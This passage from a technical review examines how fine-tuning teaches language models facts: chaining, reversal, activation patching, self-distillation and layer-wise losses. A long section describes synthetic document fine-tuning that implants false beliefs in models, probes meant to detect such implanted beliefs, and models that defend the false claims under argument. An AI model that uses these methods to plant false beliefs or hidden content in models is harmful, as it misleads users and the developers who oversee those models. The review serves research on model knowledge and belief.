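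The evidence that such facts also support inference is weaker. After Wu and colleagues trained the model to reverse some of the memorised facts, it could reverse 26% of the others, compared with 1% after ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on two-step questions was 14% both without rote learning and after 15 epochs of it, then rose to 36% after 20 epochs. A multiple-choice version of the test showed no improvement between 15 and 20 epochs, so the rise could easily be due to chance. When the facts were in the prompt, the model scored 100% on reversals and 95% on two-step questions.

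### Learning from a better-informed copy

More promising results come from a form of self-distillation that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose. It works like prompt distillation, except that the student writes its own answer *a* to the question *q*. Training then brings its predictions on that answer closer to those of the teacher, which also sees extra information *c*, such as a worked answer or a source text:

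$$L = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{student}}(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid c, q)}\right]$$

The loss is zero when the student answers as the teacher would. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a related loss that measures the difference in the opposite direction.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, totaling about 200,000 tokens, and on question-and-answer data about five times as long. Some test questions asked for the facts directly. Others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. When testing RAG, the researchers always supplied the right article.

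| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Direct questions, no false statements | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on question-and-answer pairs | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| RAG | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary SFT clearly taught the model facts that it could use when a question described them differently. The model scored 80% on indirect questions, which is good for a model that started at zero and matches the stricter score on direct questions. Shenfeld and colleagues instead interpret the SFT result as a failure to integrate the facts into the model's broader knowledge.

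The indirect questions are easier than the chains about invented couples because one article was enough to answer each question. Self-distillation's advantage may also come partly from written reasoning. With the general prompt, the teacher is told to include its thinking process, and a student that copies the teacher could learn to write out its reasoning too.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the teacher uses its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better.

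Having the student write its own answers may not suit new facts in general. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found it consistently worse than training on the teacher's answers for two sets of questions about documents. It was least efficient when the document contained the most information that the student couldn't have guessed. A student that has never seen Hanna Dressel's name will rarely write it, so it gets little practice at continuing an answer that contains the name. The paper proposes adjusting the mix of the two approaches token by token.

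### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning helped with the invented couples because it splits the question in two. Once the model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to recall where Hay was born, which it practised in training. So a model that seems unable to use a fact when answering directly may still be able to use it when writing out its reasoning, provided that each step goes in the direction the model learned.

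This helps less with reversal, because the first step is missing. A model asked which observatory Hanna Dressel founded could list every observatory it knows and recall the founder of each. That might work for the capitals of countries, but it wouldn't work for a million names.

Written reasoning also fails if nothing in the question prompts the model to recall the fact. Zhao and colleagues partly blame the reversal curse for their models' low scores on reasoning problems. The question about a diplomat's meetings doesn't mention Brenton Browder, the invented High Commissioner. Training on his record teaches the model to recall the number when given his name, but the problem requires it to recall Browder first.

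Reasoning also doesn't reliably lead a model to conclude that a new fact has replaced an old one. *The Future of Facts* fine-tuned models on sentences about invented facts, then on sentences that gave different answers. When asked for the facts, the models gave the new answers, but they still accepted the old ones as correct, although they were instructed to reason first. Some of these judgements may be reasonable, since a model that learns a second cure for an invented disease has no reason to conclude that the first doesn't work.

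A model can therefore chain two facts it learned through SFT if it writes out the steps, but it generally needs separate training examples to reverse a fact. Chaining also requires the model to recall both facts. If it recalls each one 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recall both only 64% of the time.

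## Why can a memorised fact stay unusable inside the network?

Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps, but not when they answered directly. Their weights must therefore have held both facts in some form. Several groups have looked inside fine-tuned models to find out what blocks the direct answer.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, often about 30. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. The list after a given layer is the token's state at that layer. In activation patching, researchers replace one state with a copy of another,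 run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

Dai and colleagues call the difference between fitting a fact and using it the Knowing–Using Gap. They ran SFT with LoRA on 1,000 single facts at a time for 50 epochs. One training question asks which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The chaining test combines the two by asking which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. An intersection test asks for something two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs.

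The models fitted nearly all the facts but answered at most 18% of the chaining questions. The number of facts made little difference above a low threshold. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered between 8% and 18% of them with anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts.

Models did better when they had to learn only the facts behind one question. In these separate runs, chaining succeeded 30% to 33% of the time with LoRA, and about 60% of the time when the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen models. Looser grading may explain part of this improvement, since an answer only had to contain the right name. With LoRA, the models fitted the facts after about 10 epochs on average, but the successful ones answered the chaining question reliably only after 15 to 17.

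Asking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to reason in two steps raised its chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0%. Writing out the steps helped much less here than it did with Balesni and colleagues' invented couples. Some of the remaining errors may come from the grading, which counted any answer without the expected label as wrong.

### Copying a state between layers

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching:

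1. They gave the fine-tuned model a chaining question and saved the state of the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. They ran the same question again. After a chosen target layer, they replaced the entity's state with the one saved from a different source layer.
3. They let the remaining layers run and checked the answer.
4. They repeated this for every pair of source and target layers.

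If $h_E^{(l)}$ is the entity's state after layer *l*, each patch makes the replacement

$$h_E^{(l_{\text{target}})} \leftarrow h_E^{(l_{\text{source}})}$$

For example, copying the state from layer 21 to layer 14 gives layer 15 information that would normally appear only several layers later. A model with 28 layers has 784 source-target pairs, 28 of which change nothing because the source and target are the same layer.

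| Model | Biomedical chains: unpatched | Biomedical chains: best patch | Academic chains: unpatched | Academic chains: best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

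Patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. On intersection questions, where accuracy was already high, it nearly closed the gap.

These scores are an upper bound, because a question counts as recovered if any layer pair produces the right answer, and nobody could choose the best pair without already knowing that answer. The choice of pair can add information, although Dai and colleagues argue that patching adds none. Choosing one of 784 pairs based on the known answer can supply up to log<sub>2</sub> 784, or 9.6 bits, which is enough to pick one drug from a list of 784.

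A control experiment only partly rules out luck as an explanation. Pasting in the state of an unrelated entity raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy from 12.4% to 19.4%, far less than self-patching did. But the control copied states only to the same layer, so it had 28 chances to hit the right answer by luck, compared with 784 for self-patching.

Other results are harder to attribute to luck. In runs where the model had fitted the facts but failed the chain, patching the entity gave an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.14 for a random position in the question. The best patches also followed a pattern, copying states from early or late layers into middle layers. Patches into layers near the output never helped. Much the same layer pairs worked when the state came from the trained single-fact question, so the model already forms the useful state when it answers that question.

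Dai and colleagues conclude in a preprint that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers that suffice for direct recall, but that the fact often doesn't reach the middle layers, where multi-step reasoning takes place. The patching results support this, though hindsight makes it unclear how many of the failures this explains.

### Why training may stop too early

The SFT loss gives a model no reason to make a fitted fact more usable. If $z_a$ is the score the model gives to the correct token *a* before converting scores into probabilities, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is

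$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = P(a) - 1$$

When "Hanna" has a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99. Once training has raised the probability to 0.98, the gradient is only −0.02. The gradients sent back through the layers also shrink towards zero, even if the fact is still stored in the wrong place.

Dai and colleagues repeated the patching as training went on. Before a model fitted the facts, patches rarely helped. In runs that eventually succeeded, some patch usually worked as soon as the model had fitted the facts (in 73% of Llama runs and 63% of Qwen runs), although few of the models could answer without a patch yet. Patches then worked between more and more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed one. In the failed runs, this spread stopped partway. The pattern fits the explanation that the gradient ran out, but training could also have stalled for some other reason.

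The proposed remedy, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), adds a second loss that doesn't vanish when the model has fitted the answer:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \frac{\left\| h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \right\|^2}{\left\| h_i^{\text{late}} \right\|^2}$$

The sum covers the tokens of the entity *E*. The added term pulls each token's state halfway through the network towards its state three-quarters of the way through. The later state is a fixed target during training. The training data contains no chaining questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

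| Model | Chaining after ordinary SFT | Chaining with LRSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

LRSD helped in all 12 comparisons (four models with three random seeds each), and the models still fitted about 98% of the facts. But the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap between ordinary SFT and the best patch. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so the benefit depends on which tokens the loss is applied to.

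The direction of the pull seems to matter less than the theory might suggest. In pilot runs on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised chaining accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The second result could still fit the theory, since early layers were also good sources for patches. But LRSD may help by making layers more alike, rather than by moving a fact from where the model stores it to where it is needed.

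### Structures that turn a fact into its implications

Models can sometimes use fine-tuned facts to draw new conclusions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied why a model taught that "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can work out that people in his city speak Japanese. They trained on short statements, each split into a prompt and a continuation, rather than question-and-answer pairs. Only one of the facts needed for each inference was new.

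They propose that three groups of components work together:

- **Informative components** store the new fact as a change in their weights, such as the link from John Doe to Tokyo.
- **Upstream components** process the prompt so that it activates the stored fact.
- **Downstream components** turn the result into the conclusion, for example by going from Tokyo to Japanese.

To find the informative components, Feng and colleagues estimated how much the right answer would gain if only one component *C* had its fine-tuned weights:

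$$I_C = R(W_C \leftarrow W_C') - R$$

Here *R* is the pretrained model's score for the answer, such as its log probability, and $W_C'$ are the component's weights after fine-tuning. The important changes were in early and middle layers at the person's name when the new fact was the first step of a chain, and in late layers at the last token of the prompt when it was the second.

This suggests that a model could fit a fact perfectly and still store it in the wrong layers for a particular use. To test this, they trained only some of the 32 layers of OLMo-7b, an openly published model. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the options, where 0 is the highest rank.

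| Layers trained | New fact | Conclusion, if the new fact is the first step | Conclusion, if the new fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 9 | 9.25 | 9.50 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

With only the last eight layers trained, the model memorised "John Doe lives in Tokyo" perfectly but could barely use it to infer what language he speaks. Unlike self-patching, this experiment doesn't depend on picking the best result for each question. But a good average rank doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the model drew these inferences only at certain learning rates.

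*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which transfers selected weights from a fine-tuned model to its pretrained version, also found that the model can retrieve a fine-tuned fact either while processing the entity's name or at the final token, just before it answers. One of these is sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needs both. A fact retrieved only at the final token may come too late for the model to use it in another step.

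Feng and colleagues suggest that the downstream components form during pretraining, when a model that already knows a fact is trained on one of its implications. Learning to derive the implication from the stored fact then lowers the loss. If the implication comes before the fact, the model can only memorise the implication.

The researchers tested this by continuing to train OLMo-7b on invented relations. They paired Tokyo with the tiger, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model first learned 80 facts and their implications, then 20 facts about new people. It was much worse at inferring the implications of the new facts if it had seen all the implications before the facts in the first stage. Three other models showed the same effect. Some generalisation remained even when the implications came first, and the paper has no explanation for it.

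A second prediction was that if a model learns the facts first and their implications afterwards, the weight changes from the second stage should contain the new downstream components. When the researchers added these changes to a model that had learned different "dax" facts, that model could produce the matching "wug" conclusions.

This account may explain why Balesni and colleagues' models did better when one of the two facts was old. Pretraining texts repeatedly require a model to go from Scala to facts about Scala, so the downstream components already exist. No text has trained the model to do the same for Hay, an invented person. The account also fits experiments summarised in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), in which transformers trained on single facts and some two-step combinations learned to answer two-step questions only about entities that appeared in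 those combinations.

### Active and inert facts

A model can recall some facts from pretraining but fail to use them when learning something new. Mehri and Schütze call these facts inert and the others active. In their test, a model learns to link Paris with "crab". The training data doesn't mention continents, so the model can infer the same link for Munich only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

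Each of the 11 models was fully fine-tuned for 20 epochs on statements in four wordings and tested on a fifth. All 11 fitted all of their training facts, so differences in the test scores don't come from poor fitting.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily they could read the original answers from each model's internal states. They took the state at the last token of a name such as "Paris", compressed it to a list *z* of 16 numbers, and trained a classifier to predict the continent:

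$$P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

A linear classifier like this can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. It therefore works well only if the model already separates European places from Asian ones in a simple way. Researchers also use such classifiers to test a different property, whether a model represents a claim as true.

Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with success on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many answers and training subjects there were, and how often the subjects appeared in a large body of pretraining text. Recall was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's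 accuracy.

The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model wrongly gives "zebra" for Munich, and "zebra" is the label for Asia, it has implicitly placed Munich in Asia. The implied answer was among the classifier's three most likely answers in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the three answers the pretrained model rated highest in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

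These results are correlational, since the study didn't change how readable a relation was and then measure the effect. They are also about old facts that support new ones, while the Knowing–Using Gap is about the new facts. The idea that SFT often produces inert facts is therefore a reasonable guess. The closest support comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could answer questions about people only if a linear classifier could read the facts from the person's name.

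### A word to say or an entity to read

Moving a fact to another layer won't help if the model's internal state doesn't contain it in a form the next reasoning step can use. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuning trains a model to output a word, but the next step needs the internal state the model has when it reads that word as an entity.

The experiments replaced old facts with new ones. For example, a model learned that someone was now a citizen of Japan from a statement and six paraphrases, and then had to name the head of state of that person's country. Fine-tuned models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. The original models correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same questions about the original facts. In 25% to 56% of their errors, fine-tuned models gave the intermediate result,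 such as "Japan", instead of the final answer.

Shi then replaced the state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the original model's state for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On a sentence-completion version of the test, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Pasting in the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20% accuracy in any of the models. Because the correct entity's state came from the original model, this result shows that the second step still works, but not that fine-tuning had stored the entity in a usable form.

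A training method based on this idea moves the model's state for the phrase closer to the original model's state for the entity. It raised accuracy on the 213 questions to between 62% and 71%. On Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine a new fact with an old one, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. Accuracy was 67% when the question named the intermediate entity.

Shi also tried LRSD, using Dai and colleagues' published settings. Models trained this way answered 11% to 25% of the questions, fewer than with plain fine-tuning. On Llama, LRSD preserved only 7% of the unrelated facts the model had known, compared with 65% for plain fine-tuning. This suggests that LRSD may have serious side effects, which the LRSD experiments didn't measure. The results are weaker evidence against the explanation behind LRSD, because the new facts in this test had to replace old ones. The comparison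 also comes from a preprint that proposes a competing method.

### What would decide between the explanations

All four explanations imply that a model can store a fact in its weights without being able to use it, and that lowering the loss on the answer doesn't guarantee that the fact is stored in a usable form. They differ on what is missing when the model can't use the fact.

| Source | Why a fitted fact may be unusable | What should help |
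|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | It doesn't reach the layers that carry out the next step | Moving the model's own state to those layers |
| Feng and colleagues | It is in the wrong layers for that step, or no downstream components lead to the conclusion | Training the right layers, and training on implications of facts the model already knows |
| Mehri and Schütze, extended to new facts | A linear classifier can't easily read it from the subject's state | Training that makes it easier to read |
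| Shi | The state doesn't resemble the entity that the next step needs | Training the state to match that entity |

Getting facts into suitable layers isn't always enough. Balesni and colleagues trained the two facts of each chain into layers in the right order, but accuracy didn't rise above chance. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that higher layers often don't use the intermediate entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly. The order of the steps may not be fixed, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that at the last token, entities from later steps are often easier to read than those from earlier steps, even in shallow layers.

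A fairer test of self-patching would choose one pair of layers using half of the chaining questions and test it on the other half. If accuracy stayed near 50%, the model's own states would be enough, and misplaced facts would explain many of the failures. If accuracy fell to LRSD's level, choosing layers with hindsight would account for much of the reported recovery. Researchers could also paste in the original model's state for the intermediate entity, such as IGFBP3. Shi's explanation would be favoured if this worked but moving the model's own state did not.

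Training a model on two-step questions about some new facts could test the role of downstream components. If the components are specific to each entity, training on questions that go through IGFBP3 should help with other new facts that lead to IGFBP3, but not with chains through a different gene. Balesni and colleagues' results fit the second part of this prediction, because training on 450 chains didn't help with the other 243. They didn't test the first part, which would require new facts that lead to a person from one of the trained chains.

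To test whether readability itself makes a fact usable, researchers would need two versions of a model that recall the same new facts equally well but differ in how accurately a linear classifier can read those facts. If both versions answered chaining questions equally well, readability would be only a sign that a fact is usable, not the cause.

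## Does the model treat the new fact as true?

A model can recall a fact and reason with it without treating it as true. A model prompted to pretend that Hanna Dressel founded the Pellworth Observatory can answer questions about her correctly and still drop the claim as soon as someone objects. Slocum and colleagues designed their tests of belief depth to detect this difference. They mainly used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), so most of the evidence about belief comes from training on documents, not SFT.

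The researchers taught the model mostly false claims, which it can't have learned from accurate pretraining texts. Because the model often already knew the truth, they could also see whether it returned to its old knowledge under pressure.

### Three properties of a belief

One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. If the model treats this claim as true, that should show up in three ways.

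The first is generality, which means the model uses the claim when the question doesn't mention it. In one test, the model roughly estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The answer depends partly on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A judge (Claude 4 Sonnet) decides whether the reasoning fits the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers discard answers too vague to classify.

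A belief should also be robust. In the hardest test, a second model argues against the claim for four turns of conversation and points out contradictions that follow from it.

Finally, the model should represent the claim internally as it represents true statements. To measure this, the researchers train a truth probe on true and false statements of general knowledge. The probe is a linear classifier that estimates, from the model's internal state *h* at the last token of a statement, the probability that the statement is true. The researchers then apply the probe to both versions of the claim. The model passes on a given question only if the probe gets both versions wrong:

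$$P(\text{true} \mid h_{450}) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{true} \mid h_{350}) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the probe gives 0.8 for 450 °F and 0.6 for 350 °F, the model fails because the probe still classifies the old belief, 350 °F, as true.

### How SDF teaches a claim

SDF starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting arguments and some consequences. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once.

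For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for one epoch on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using LoRA and a pretraining-style loss. The web pages, together with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. Without the web pages and marker, a model that had learned false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease tended to mention the drug in answers about other subjects.

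The synthetic documents for one claim totalled about 20 million tokens, and models usually began to favour a claim after 1 million to 5 million. Ten short question-and-answer pairs about a fact contain only about 200 tokens.

There were 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
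| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough to find the error on inspection |
| Plainly false science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |

### SDF against prompting and direct editing

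Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of changing a model's answers, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. AlphaEdit changes the weights directly so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new answer. Each edit covers one short statement, so they had to break the description of the false world into many single-sentence edits.

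AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. It often taught the model one part of a claim without the rest, and making more edits per claim didn't reliably help.

Prompting was much better at generality. Models with a persuasive prompt used the false claims in related tasks about as readily as SDF models did. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels derived from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a master's programme in finance should require psychology courses, the prompted model and the SDF model both recommended them and cited an invented 2018 study. The AlphaEdit model gave balanced advice that didn't mention the claim.

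Prompted models often gave up the claim when the researchers asked them to examine their beliefs or when another model argued with them, whereas SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on open questions but, like the prompted models, did badly when told to scrutinise its answers. This is good evidence that the robustness tests can detect pretence.

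Reasoning for longer made little difference to SDF models. The researchers taught false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it noted that 350 °F was common advice for cakes but still concluded that 450 °F, the false claim, was best. Developers have had little reason to reward such models for questioning what they know, which may explain the finding.

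SDF was weakest on plainly false claims. For example, one model used an inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. The probability a model gave a claim before training, measured with multiple-choice questions, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked on most tests.

This weakness matters less for someone who wants to add true facts. Nothing in a model's basic knowledge contradicts the founding of a new observatory, so the model should accept such a fact as easily as the plausible claims. But the results for events after the cutoff are hard to interpret, because the original model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. It also refused to answer half of the open questions about these events, compared with 20% after SDF, and the scores exclude refusals. Events before the cutoff are a better test, since SDF had to override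 something the model had already been trained on.

### What the truth probes detect

After either prompting or SDF, the standard truth probe classified the false version of most claims as true and the original version as false. The exceptions were the most implausible claims. If prompted models pass this test but then abandon the claim under pressure, passing it isn't enough to establish belief.

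A stricter test, the adversarial probe, includes implanted claims in its training examples and searches for any direction in the model's internal states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to teach one 8-billion-parameter Llama model 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted true claims serve as a control, because without them the probe could succeed just by detecting what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

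The adversarial probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The misses on later events are weak evidence of belief, because the model had never read what really happened, so the probe may have had nothing to detect. The three misses on earlier events are stronger evidence.

The model may still treat a claim as true even if the probe detects it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that language. It relied partly on a feature of the model that responds to how normal a text seems.

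### Varied documents or reworded ones

The most useful experiment on whether SFT can teach facts tested the effect of variety in the training text. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. A single prompt produced only paraphrases of the same description, while more prompts produced documents that differed in type, purpose and subject.

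When asked directly, a model trained only on paraphrases asserted the claim about as readily as one trained on varied documents. But variety helped a great deal when a task required the model to use the claim without a reminder. Direct questions alone would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers conclude that varied documents make the model connect a claim with the rest of its knowledge. This is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from recall. The description of the false world includes consequences of the claim, and varied documents are likely to state more of them. If one document is a safety manual for bakeries with very hot ovens, the model can answer a question about bakery safety without making an inference. Synthetic corpora for true facts have the same problem.

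The variety of documents seems to matter more than the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set for the same number of training steps worked about as well. But for one implausible claim, reducing the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief on open questions from 80% to 50%. Plain explanatory text worked less well than documents, even with the same number of tokens.

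Paraphrases of a detailed description give a model more to learn from than most SFT datasets do. If 40,000 of them taught a model to assert a claim but did much less to make it use the claim elsewhere, ten rewordings of a single question seem unlikely to do better.

### Belief from questions and answers

None of these studies applied all three kinds of test to a fact that a model had learned only from short question-and-answer pairs. In the closest experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on longer conversations instead of documents. A language model wrote these conversations, in which an assistant's reply supports the false claim.

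When the loss covered both sides of the conversation, training on conversations worked as well as training on documents. When it covered only the assistant's replies, as in SFT, the model believed the claims less. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that predicting the user's messages trains the model on more connections between the claim and its subject, including some in the opposite direction.

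SFT can still work despite the reduced effect. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts only conversations, so the researchers also used this method on three sizes of GPT-4.1. If the service computes the loss only on replies, as is usual, this was SFT in the full sense. The models strongly adopted the false claims, and the largest did so most strongly. However, the tests measured only the models' outputs, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the models' internal states.

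The conversations are also much more detailed than a typical factual training pair, such as a question about the temperature answered with "450 °F". In one conversation, a user asks for sources for a baking course. The reply states the 450 °F standard four times, gives four technical reasons for it and attributes it to a textbook and two cookery schools. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can come to believe a fact from questions and answers if the answers are as rich and varied as documents, but it doesn't show that short answers would be enough.

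A little indirect evidence suggests that a model wouldn't deeply believe facts taught with short answers. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained it mainly on documents that assumed one of thousands of false facts, with the fact placed before each document. Adding short questions and answers to the training data didn't increase belief, apparently because the answers contain no reasoning and so don't teach the model to use a fact in other tasks. An earlier version with short answers got the model to follow 90% of the facts, but made it more likely to say that it was relying on the prompt. In both cases the fact was in the prompt, so neither result measures how deeply a model believes a fact that short answers have put into its weights.

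### Training on text that denies the claim

If a model formed beliefs by evaluating its training documents, it should reject documents labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer notice also listed the untrue parts, and a third version attributed the document to "Makebelievistan".

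The notices weakened the models' belief only in the plainly false claims. Models trained on documents about more plausible claims asserted them almost as strongly as they did without the notices. When asked directly, the models could identify such documents as untrustworthy, but they apparently did not use this ability during training.

The training loss probably explains this. The notice is a few dozen tokens long, and the several hundred tokens after it are written as if the claim were true. The model predicts those tokens better if it learns the claim. Also learning that the claim holds only in documents with a notice would not lower the loss further, because every document about the claim has one.

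A different kind of warning did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt after training, the model no longer asserted the claim. A similar instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but didn't always prevent it. The researchers suggest that the model learned the answers as part of a role. The prompt can therefore strongly affect what a model learns from an answer in SFT, even though the loss covers only the answer.

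More recent experiments suggest that the form of the denial matters too. In an informal report on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan followed up a paper on this effect, called negation neglect. Models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but they believed its content much less if it was attributed to a known fiction author or if a credible expert denied it. Perhaps these framings work because pretraining texts contain many examples of them. Slocum and colleagues instead varied who supported a claim in the documents, and found that it made no difference whether those people were famous experts or unknown.

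All these documents assert the claim at length and deny it in one place, so the results don't show that a model would treat a claim as true after training on texts that argue against it throughout.

### Signs of doubt, and a weaker sense of what is real

For comparison with their main method, Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 ordinary SDF models from Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They looked for signs of doubt in the models' internal states.

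Their measure uses a Jacobian lens, a method for translating a state in the middle of the network into the words it points towards. For the state $h_l$ after layer *l*, the lens computes a score for every token:

$$\text{scores} = W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The fitted matrix $J_l$ approximates what the remaining layers would do to the state, norm rescales the result, and $W$ is the model's final matrix. The falsity readout is the number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten highest-scoring tokens, averaged over positions and layers.

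| Model | Claim in its prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | False, and the model trained on it | 0.006 |
| SDF | False, and the model did not train on it | 0.324 |

For false claims, the original model's readout averaged about one word of doubt for every two lists of ten words. After SDF, false claims that the model had trained on produced no more words of doubt than true claims did in the original model. Other false claims still produced words of doubt in the SDF models, so the models hadn't lost the ability to represent falsehood.

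The readout can separate a model that rejects a claim from one that accepts it, but a low readout doesn't guarantee that the model holds the claim firmly. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe facts in its prompt also had a very low readout, but it kept to the false claim after two objections in only 47% of conversations. The original model did so in 0.6%. The trained model was no more likely to keep to claims with a lower readout after the objections (the correlation was 0.03).

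SDF also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones. The test pairs 24 real entities with 24 invented ones of the same type, such as the mineral olivine and the invented mineral "orrenite". The models classify each entity as real or fictional, and the test compares the probabilities of the two answers. Separation is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the invented ones.

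| Model | Real entities | Invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The whole decline came from the invented entities. The models became more likely to accept unfamiliar entities as real, although each had trained on only one false claim. They still rated famous fictional places and characters, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, as unlikely to be real, with an average probability of 0.063.

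This makes belief harder to measure, because if training makes a model more likely to accept unfamiliar things in general, some of its apparent belief in a new claim may be credulity. It is also a practical problem, since a developer who teaches a model about one new observatory wouldn't want it to start saying that nonexistent observatories are real. The experiment used a small model and doesn't establish whether documents about true facts have the same effect.

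### Whether the belief shapes later learning

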